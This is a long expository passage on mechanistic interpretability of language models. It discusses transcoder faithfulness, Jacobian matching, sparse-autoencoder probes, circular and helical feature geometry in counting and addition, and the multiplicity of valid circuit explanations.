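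Olah then made one data point account for 5 per cent of the training data. The point $p$ has a 1 for each of the first three inputs and a 0 for all the others. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds to $p$ and writes out $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants learned in training. The features for the three separate inputs also changed direction, so that they stay off when the input is $p$. The original layer has no such mechanism and treats $p$ like any other input.

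A memorising feature lowers the sparsity penalty because it reproduces $p$ alone, whereas the transcoder would otherwise need three active features to do so faithfully. If $p$ makes up 5 per cent of the data, using one feature instead of three reduces the average number of active features by 0.1. But the transcoder then makes errors on combinations that are rare in training. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the product of the two determined whether memorising features formed.

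A simplified version with invented weights shows what can go wrong. It uses only the first three inputs and only non-negative values, so the original returns its input unchanged. The memorising feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. The feature for the first input is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-x_3)$, and the other two inputs have matching features. The training data contain only $p$ and cases where at most one of the three inputs is active.

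| Input | In the training data? | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | Yes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | No | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | No | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The transcoder makes no errors in training, but it outputs nothing on (1, 1, 0). The last row shows a small intervention on $p$. Lowering the first input changes one output of the original network but all three outputs of the transcoder.

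At $p$ itself, an attribution graph would show a single active feature and an error term of zero, so a reader would see no sign of a problem and would conclude that the layer recognises this particular combination. Olah's actual training data are more varied than the data in this example, so a trained transcoder can go wrong in fewer ways.

A memorising feature isn't always a mistake. Language models probably memorise some of the text they see repeatedly, and a faithful transcoder should then have features for that text. But a person who finds such a feature can't tell from the feature alone whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

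Olah also gives a reason why a transcoder's computation can't differ too much from the original network's. Each transcoder has only one non-linear step in which to produce the right result, and its output has to match the original's before the next layer begins. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This protection seems weaker for cross-layer transcoders, since an early feature can write directly to a much later layer and skip the original's intermediate steps.

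### Matching the Jacobian

The last row of the table suggests a way to detect the problem, which is to compare how the two layers respond to small changes. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. At $p$, the two Jacobians in the example are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

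Each output in the original depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder it also depends on the other two inputs, which should have no effect on it.

Olah proposes adding the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, which comes to 6 in the example. In a real model, computing both matrices for every training input would be extremely expensive. It is much cheaper to pick a random direction $v$ and compare only how the two layers respond to a small step that way. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

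$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\rVert_2^2 = \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

so many cheap comparisons average out to the full one.

With this term in the loss, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three separate inputs still pointed slightly away from their correct directions.

A transcoder could also learn to get around the sparsity penalty by using features with large weights and strongly negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the penalty, but they still have a large effect on the Jacobian. Olah says that a tanh penalty, like the one Ameisen and colleagues used, helps significantly against this.

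Another difficulty is that superposition makes a perfect match undesirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is active, the layer responds strongly along that feature's direction and weakly along about nine others, because they share those neurons. A transcoder that reproduced all the weak responses would copy the interference that researchers want to remove. Olah therefore wants a closer match but not an exact one, though nobody has a rule for how close is close enough. He presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

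### How faithful are trained transcoders?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports Jacobian comparisons for trained language models, and the results are not encouraging. In the main example, layer 22 of Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 when each matrix was treated as one long vector.

Nearly all of this agreement came from "neuron features", which have encoder and decoder vectors close to those of one neuron in the original layer. On their own, they reached about the same 0.3, while the remaining features together reached only about 0.05. Olah's argument about superposition gives a reason not to expect a similarity of 1, but it doesn't explain this pattern. In his account, features spread over several neurons produce the strong responses, so a transcoder that had found those features should match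 the original layer well on those responses.

The other features also depended on chance. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. At most of the sizes they tried, most of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other. If two equally good transcoders describe the same layer with different features, it is hard to argue that both lists show the steps the layer takes.

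The comparison also shows that matching a model's predictions and reconstructing its MLP outputs are different goals, though researchers often treat them as one. One replacement model kept only the most active neurons in each layer and passed the result through one trained linear map. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of transcoders, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. So part of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

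The Jacobian describes only very small changes, and the researchers didn't test whether the features respond correctly to larger interventions. They worked mostly with per-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be the least like neurons, which they take as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. Transcoders did better on narrow concepts. They had a feature that fired on the right phrase for 75.6 per cent of 1,500 common two-word phrases, while almost none of the phrases had such a neuron.

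*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a model whose features are known, so researchers can check the ones a transcoder finds. The vectors that the transcoder wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. According to the paper, a sparse autoencoder can reach a low error with convenient features that the model doesn't use, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does across many inputs. But a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1 per cent, so a low error is poor evidence that the features are right.

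Transcoders can be trained for more than reconstruction. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes transcoders trained to approximate the MLP layers of a reasoning model. The researchers tested them by replacing some layers and leaving the others as they were. When they removed a training term called the bridging loss, the hidden states stayed close to the original's, but the partly replaced models' predictions became substantially worse, which a test of hidden states alone would have missed. With the bridging loss, the predictions got steadily closer to the original's as more original layers were put back. This suggests that each substitute does its own layer's job without relying on later substitutes to correct it.

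### Unusual text

A transcoder may fail to find features in text unlike its training data. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request, the graph had almost nothing but error terms on the scrambled words, so a person reading it could not have predicted the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues don't find the transcoder's failure surprising, given how far the prompt was from ordinary text.

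Readers can at least see this failure, because a large error term shows that the features explain little. Measuring the error can therefore reveal missing features but not false ones. The memorising feature in Olah's example gives the right answer at $p$ by the wrong computation, so it produces no error.

In 2024, Sam Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which are graphs of the sparse-autoencoder features that influence a chosen output. They applied them to a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. In its training data, gender correlated with occupation, so the classifier could rely on cues to either. People read the features that influenced the classifier and removed those they judged to concern gender. The classifier then generalised better to data in which gender did not predict occupation.

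People judged from the feature labels alone which parts of the computation would mislead the classifier on new data, and they were right. A neuron printout doesn't support this kind of prediction. Marks stresses that the method needed no labelled examples that separated gender from occupation. Almost every other method needs such examples.

This evidence weakened when someone found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which means the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks says this lowers his confidence that the method will work on harder cases, though he still thinks the argument for it is sound. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues add in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that this success and others like it each concern a single example, and that the comparisons vary in rigour.

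### Google DeepMind's probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same hope on a different task. They trained probes on the layer 20 hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, to detect harmful intent in prompts. Some were ordinary linear probes, and others could use only a few sparse-autoencoder features.

They expected the second type of probe to generalise better. If the features match the concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a handful of them should pick out the concepts that matter and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. To test this, they trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises, and harmless requests that contained alarming text but asked only for something like a list of synonyms.

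The result was the opposite of what the researchers expected. The linear probes scored 0.999 on the new data, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

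Another test suggests that the autoencoder loses information needed on new data, even when its reconstructions look almost complete on familiar data. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructions instead of the original hidden states. This lowered performance by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on the new data, more than 25 times as much.

Smith and colleagues list several explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones, so that fitting a sparse probe would not favor the real ones.

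Inspecting the features did help in another way, by showing that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the training data contained questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction probably improved the linear probes too.

Marks disputes what the negative result shows. He argues that even if an autoencoder had split the activations perfectly into concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise any better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding to decide which features a classifier may rely on, as in the occupation study. Another commenter in the same discussion noted that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A better test would then be to predict the model's behaviour,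 such as whether it will refuse.

That last objection matters because a good description of a network should predict the network's behaviour, not other people's labels. The experiment also used sparse autoencoders, not transcoders or circuits. But Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar result when they compared the two kinds of probe with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts to new data. On average, ordinary linear probes did better in all four settings. These results suggest that sparse features don't automatically generalise better, even when people can interpret them.

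### Predictions about interventions

When someone changes a feature, the graph predicts the order of effects better than their size, and errors in size grow over the layers. The same weakness appears in how strongly researchers have to change features in their experiments. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, rather than to zero, to change the output noticeably. Features they inserted from other prompts often needed activations far above their usual level.

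A person can usually predict from the graph which way an intervention will move the output, but has to find the necessary strength by trial. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and its graph contains a group for saying "A" as the second letter. Setting this group to the negative of its original value had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required five times that strength. This is partly because the group has only one feature, while the group for "D" has six. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Features that were inactive at first could also switch on and compensate for the change.

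### Predictions stated in advance

Another weakness of most of these studies is that researchers usually see the graph and the model's answer together. Someone who already knows that the model said "Austin" can find a story that leads to that answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recent critics want interpretability research to produce falsifiable, reproducible claims, and one way to do this is to write down the prediction before running the model.

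*Before the Choice* (2026) comes close to this standard, although it tests a probe and not a feature circuit. The study uses the probe to look for signs, in a language model's internal state, of a choice the model has yet to make. The researchers announced beforehand that the probe had to beat four simpler methods, with the lower end of a 95 per cent interval for each advantage above zero. It beat one of the four. The probe was right about 2 per cent of the time, while a method that used features of the prompt's text and the model's observed choice between two options was right 19.5 per cent of the time. Without the fixed criterion, the one success could easily have been presented as the main result. The plan also allowed follow-up tests only if the probe met the criterion, so the researchers did not test whether the signs they were looking for affect the model's choice.

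Attribution graphs can also support statistical predictions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tests whether the shape of a graph predicts how accurately a linear probe will detect a concept at a given layer. A trained predictor used 35 measurements of each graph, such as node counts, averaged over 100 prompts. Its predictions for unseen combinations of concept and layer correlated with the probes' actual accuracy at between 0.72 and 0.96. So the graphs carry information about something outside themselves, but the predictor didn't follow any steps from feature to feature, and it predicted the success of a probe rather than the behaviour of the model.

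*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives an example closer to how a person would use a graph. Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many of the active features concerned rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the features had indicated the subject before the word "River" appeared.

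The researchers found this graph by having GPT-5.4 rate 1,000 graphs, then examining the top ten by hand and choosing two. Because they selected the graph this way, its successful prediction doesn't show how often such predictions succeed. A reader who saw only the prompt and the word "Fork" might well have guessed that a river came next. To show that the graph adds something, researchers would have to compare guesses made with the graph to guesses made from the text alone, over many prompts not selected for being interesting.

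## What if the computation runs on curves and not on lines?

A description can predict a network's output and still divide the computation into pieces that the network doesn't use. A feature with one direction and one strength suits a property that a text can have more or less of, such as sarcasm, but it suits the days of the week less well. Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday, and the seven days can't be placed along a straight line so that every pair of neighbours is equally close. In several language models, the representations of the days form a circle instead, which takes two dimensions.

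People sometimes cite such circles as proof that representations aren't linear. To clear up this confusion, Olah wrote in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that *Toy Models of Superposition* had mixed up two claims in its definition, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly. By the second he means that features combine by addition, and that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity.

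A circle can meet both conditions. If the vector (1, 0) represents Monday, then (0.3, 0) represents Monday weakly and (2, 0) represents it strongly. The angle gives the day, the distance from the centre gives the intensity, and the vector adds to the vectors of other features. The onion representations in small recurrent networks fail the second condition because changing the magnitude can change which token the network has stored.

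Olah considers addition and scaling much more important than the number of dimensions. If some features need several dimensions, researchers can keep most of their methods. For instance, a linear probe for Tuesday still works when the days of the week lie on a circle, since Tuesday lies along one direction. If features didn't add and scale, researchers would have to rethink even what the weights mean.

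### When a circle is a single feature

Any two features can be plotted on a plane, so researchers need a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its space can split it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. Or they may form a mixture, which roughly means they are never active together, as with separate features for breeds of dog. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

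On a circle of radius 1, the coordinates satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. If $x$ is 0.6, $y$ can only be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Real activations never meet conditions like independence exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions and plotting the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. They don't know whether the other high-scoring groups have meanings that people have missed, or whether interpretable features of this kind are rare.

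Finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues tested this by intervening on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which could do the tasks they studied. Mistral got 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" right, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama got 29 and 143 right, while GPT-2 got 8 and 10. At the token for the day, they moved the activations to the point on the circle for a different day. They also set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so the model could get the day only from the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations at that token.

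The circle in Mistral also has meaningful positions between the days. "Very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. Olah suggests this kind of continuity as a reason to speak of one multi-dimensional feature rather than several features that happen to share a plane.

Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary numbers for the addition itself. They could find the circle at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, where layer 18 combines the month or day with the number of steps, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. Even when the model got a month question wrong, copying its internal total into an addition problem produced the correct total (30 for "twenty months after October") 63 per cent of the time.

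The two sets of results are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the input to the calculation. The circle is how the model stores the day or month, not how it adds.

### The Clock

The addition itself does seem to use circles, but they are circles of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine quantities describe much of how the models represent a number $a$:

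$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The first quantity grows steadily along a line. Each value of $T$ adds a circle that the number goes around once every $T$ steps. A line and one circle together make a helix, which is shaped like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call a line with all four circles a helix.

They propose that the models add by rotating, a procedure called the Clock, which earlier researchers had described in small networks trained on modular addition. For example, 6 + 9 modulo 10 is the last digit of the sum. On the circle with $T = 10$, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

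A network holds the coordinates of these points, not their angles, so it needs a formula such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

With $\alpha = 216°$ and $\beta = 324°$, this gives $(-0.81)(0.81) - (-0.59)(-0.59) \approx -1$. The matching formula for the sine gives 0, so the result is the point (−1, 0), which is at 180 degrees. Rotating by a fixed angle would be a linear operation, but here the angle depends on the other number, so the computation has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Adding separate contributions from the two numbers can't do this, which is also why a transcoder needs look-up features between the numbers and their sum.

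In GPT-J, the model examined most closely, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the helix fitted to the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose nine-dimensional summary of them. The helix therefore captures most of what the model needs for addition. But the general summary did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the representation of numbers probably has other structure too.

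Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the formula above to build the helix for the sum, but they could not isolate this central step in the model.

Feucht and colleagues narrowed the gap for Llama-3.1-8B. The 28 neurons that do its addition fall into groups, each computing the sum on circles of one period. Linear probes for these circles, trained only on plain sums, also worked on calendar questions. For "What is four months after March?", the model's internal total is 7. Using the probes to set that total to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such changes generally shifted the answers as expected. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

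### A rotation or a table?

The feature circuit for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has look-up features and separate paths for the last digit and the size, but no visible rotation.

| | Clock | Transcoder graph |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | How a model represents numbers | Which features affect which |
| Last digit | 6 and 9 rotate to 5 | "_6 + _9" activates "sum ends in 5" |
| Size | Position on the circle of 100 and along the line | "Near 36 plus near 60" activates "near 92" |
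| Left open | How the MLP layers perform the rotation | The rule that the look-up features share |

Ameisen and colleagues call the two approaches complementary because theirs begins with the steps of the computation and Kantamneni and Tegmark's begins with the representation. They see their features as roughly high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. The circle of ten gives the last digit exactly, and the circle of a hundred gives the approximate size.

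Each account supplies something the other lacks. The look-up features show a way to get from two numbers to a sum, the step Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The Clock shows why the entries in the table fit together, since a single rotation rule covers all 100 ordered pairs of last digits.

The accounts also partly disagree. Some important transcoder features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, and no combination of the helix's cycles describes these features well. Ameisen and colleagues take this as a sign that the helix is only approximate. They also acknowledge that their own features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic ones may be artefacts of an underlying circle. Part of the disagreement may arise because the two groups studied different models.

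Researchers have revised their account of the neurons even in small networks that learn only modular addition. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the original analysis described the neurons in every layer with trigonometric functions of degree two, which include products of sines and cosines. Later work found that degree one, with no products, fits the first layer better. Several explanations of how the neurons use a circle are consistent with finding one in the representation.

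### Counting characters in a line

The two kinds of description are easier to compare when they concern the same computation in the same model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides such a case by examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails or court rulings. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface.

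The model receives tokens, which don't indicate their length in characters. To place a line break, it has to count the characters since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

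Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph. In it, features for the position in the line and the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the limit. The distance features, together with features for the planned next word, lead to features that predict a line break.

Ten features track the position. Each is active over a range of counts (one from about 35 to 55, another from 45 to 65), and at most positions two are active at once. This overlap suggested that the features correspond to sections of a continuous curve. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between them. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near their own directions.

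A linear probe also predicts the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), even though the counts don't lie along a line. The probe uses a direction in which the curve rises steadily, so the curve's twists barely affect the prediction. A successful linear probe therefore can't show that a quantity is one-dimensional.

The model uses the curve. Deleting the six dimensions substantially hurt the model only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activations for the position in the example with the average activations for another count.

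### Why a curve is useful here

If the 150 counts lay along a line, spacing them far enough apart to distinguish neighbours would make the largest vector far longer than the smallest, and normalisation makes such differences in length hard to use. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The twisting curve keeps neighbours distinguishable and the vectors similar in length in only six dimensions.

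A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads do this by rotating the curve for counts until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A circle shows the principle, again with invented numbers. Place the count $c$ at an angle of $2c$ degrees and the width $w$ at $2w$ degrees, and let the head turn the counts forward by 10 degrees. Its score is then

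$$\cos(2w - 2c - 10)^\circ$$

The score peaks when five characters remain, whether the line of text holds 50 characters or 80. If the count and the limit each lay along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit.

On this plain circle the peak is broad. With a width of 50 and a count of 25, the score is still 0.77. The extra bends in the real curve make the peak narrower. The model also uses several heads with different rotations, because one of these heads alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

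The last step can be linear. The number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary mostly separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. One computation can therefore include both curved and linear steps.

Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that the counting heads sometimes attend to "@@", a marker that can open a line in records of code changes. When they inserted it into the aluminium sentence without changing the line's length, it diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of the 180 two-character insertions they tested, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly from code. The result supports their account of the heads but doesn't favour the curve over the features, since either description can include those heads.

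### A true but long description

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two views of the same object. They think the features may well describe the computation correctly but break it into needlessly many pieces, a problem they call a "complexity tax". If ten features cover the count and ten cover the line width, a person has to read the 100 weights between them to understand one rotation.

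The curve was also hard to find. The researchers first tried probes without looking at any features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned that position and line width were separate variables only by looking at the features. To describe the curve, they also needed a known quantity they could vary, and they relied on features alone to explain the choice of the next word.

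On this view, the only drawback of reading the features is the extra effort. The argument is strongest if the features divide the curve naturally. The character count features seem to do so, because dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, although some features split further by line width.

The character count may be a favourable case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data made from known curves and surfaces. When about four features were active at a time, a small fixed group of features covered each shape. With fewer active, unrelated groups of features each covered part of a shape, and with more, many redundant features were active at every point. In language models, they found that features split some parts of a shape too finely and covered others several times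 over.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some familiar problems with autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained from different random starts may find different features because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. Changing one feature may have little effect, or a strange one, because it pushes the activations off the curve. The same reasoning might apply to the pairs of transcoders that shared few features, but this is only a guess, since Bhalla and colleagues studied autoencoders. They conclude that interpretability should treat geometric objects as its basic units. For now, they recover many of these objects by looking for groups of features whose activity is strongly correlated, positively or negatively.

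### The strong feature hypothesis

Other critics think the problem may go beyond extra effort. They object to the "strong feature hypothesis", their name for the claim that a network represents everything it computes as directions, each with a single meaning that people can state. If it were true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network. The critics accept that many such directions exist, but no number of examples shows that the network represents everything this way.

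A larger dictionary of features can be a worse description of the computation. Suppose a network represents objects with four directions for materials and five for shapes. A large dictionary could instead learn 20 features, one for each combination, so that each object needs only one active feature instead of two. Every entry could be accurate, even though the network has no separate unit for "glass cube". The dictionary would also hide how the network handles a combination absent from its training data.

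Some variables may also make no sense on their own. A programmer understands a loop counter by reading the loop, and a list of the times it equals 7 would explain very little. The line-break features were a little like this. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on specially constructed text. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats the study on other models, finds similar position features and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

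The most far-reaching objection is that a system can behave as if it follows a rule without representing the rule anywhere. A chess program may rank one move above another because it scored better in a search through thousands of continuations. The program stores the resulting ranking, but no single variable holds the reason for it, so a feature for the chosen move would be real but explain almost nothing about why the program chose it.

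A middle position holds that features can be useful ways to group inputs without being the network's own variables. Software testers often group inputs this way, dividing a program's possible inputs into classes that it should treat alike and then checking each class. "Between 35 and 55 characters" is a useful class even if the model handles the count continuously. However, a description built from such classes may generalise differently from the network. Defenders of this position also say that researchers can be confident of having found a network's real units only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

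The evidence on character counts favours the curve as the more natural unit, because the features' approximation of the averages has kinks that the averages themselves lack. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that moving activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's output smoothly. But the kinks are slight, so a person who reasons from the ten features should seldom be wrong about line breaks.

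## What should give way when the criteria disagree?

The ten position features and the twisting curve lead to nearly the same predictions about line breaks, so a person can use whichever is more convenient. Other choices require giving up more. A graph may be short because it omits steps that the network takes, and a dictionary may cover more of the computation while each of its features applies to less of it. Several explanations can also pass the same tests while contradicting one another.

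### Seven Copenhagen features or one layer of them

In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3, partly by folding a chain of seven Copenhagen features into the first layer.

Such chains make sense because the residual stream vector grows longer with depth in many models. Normalisation divides by the length of the whole stream, so a signal of length 2 is scaled to a fifth when the stream has length 10 but only a fiftieth when it has length 100. Later layers therefore have to keep strengthening a signal to keep it readable. A reader learns little from seeing the same signal strengthened seven times, and a single missing feature would stop them from tracing the chain back to the prompt.

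But the folding also hides the loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph can't show it, because its Copenhagen features are all in the first layer and edges run only from earlier layers to later ones.

The two graphs therefore make different predictions. If someone suppresses the Denmark features halfway up the original network, later Copenhagen activity should weaken according to the per-layer graph, but not according to the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original network has the loop.

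The scores favour the folded version. On another prompt, its replacement score was 0.61 against 0.37, although completeness was almost equal (0.80 and 0.78). A longer path has more chances to run into an error term. If we treat completeness as the share that survives each step, and borrow the path lengths from the Copenhagen prompt, we get

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

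This mixes two prompts and is only a rough guide, but it comes close to the real scores. Shorter paths alone could explain most of the difference, so the higher score is poor evidence that the network itself uses the shortcut.

Some evidence also counts against the shortcuts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the per-layer features unlike neurons matched the original layer worst, and that cross-layer features resembled neurons less the more they wrote to later layers (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93).

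Grouping the seven Copenhagen features by hand would provide most of the brevity without deleting the loop, but it would take more work and break more chains.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Enlarging the dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, so fewer chains end in error terms. But the features become narrower, until none is active on all twelve prompts that end in "during". The predicted effects of disturbances also match those in the original network slightly less well.

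*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives a reason to be cautious about the extra features. It compares pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starts. The table counts a feature as shared if the other transcoder in the pair had one with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

| Features in the dictionary | Shared features | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
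|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | About 30% | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | About 13% | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | About 2% | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about thirty times larger added some 12,000 features that a second run also found, and nearly a million that the second run did not find.

Many of the features that didn't resemble neurons had hardly moved from their random starting directions. The median cosine similarity between their trained and initial encoder vectors was 0.48, whereas unrelated directions would score close to 0. Under a different training method, most active features did move far from where they started. Still, a feature that partly retains its random starting direction is a doubtful candidate for a step in the network's computation.

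A person who wants to trace a single unusual prompt needs a large dictionary, because a small one may have no suitable feature for it, and then the graph fills up with error terms. But the narrow features of a large dictionary are a poor basis for claiming that a step recurs across many prompts, unless someone first shows that they work as a group.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

Even when a description passes every test, competing descriptions may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by choosing networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

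They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the whole job alone. They tested every combination of neurons and connections with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

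Méloux and colleagues then worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and 56 such formulas were simple enough for a network of this depth. They took two formulas and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate values. They tested each candidate match by swapping values between runs, as Sutter and colleagues did with the name task. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

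Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so language models, which have to use their neurons for many tasks, may also have fewer. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

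Having more than one explanation isn't always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so there can't be only one. For example, a chip can be described in terms of gates or transistors without contradiction. Méloux and colleagues, however, held the level fixed and counted explanations as incompatible only if they involved different algorithms or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

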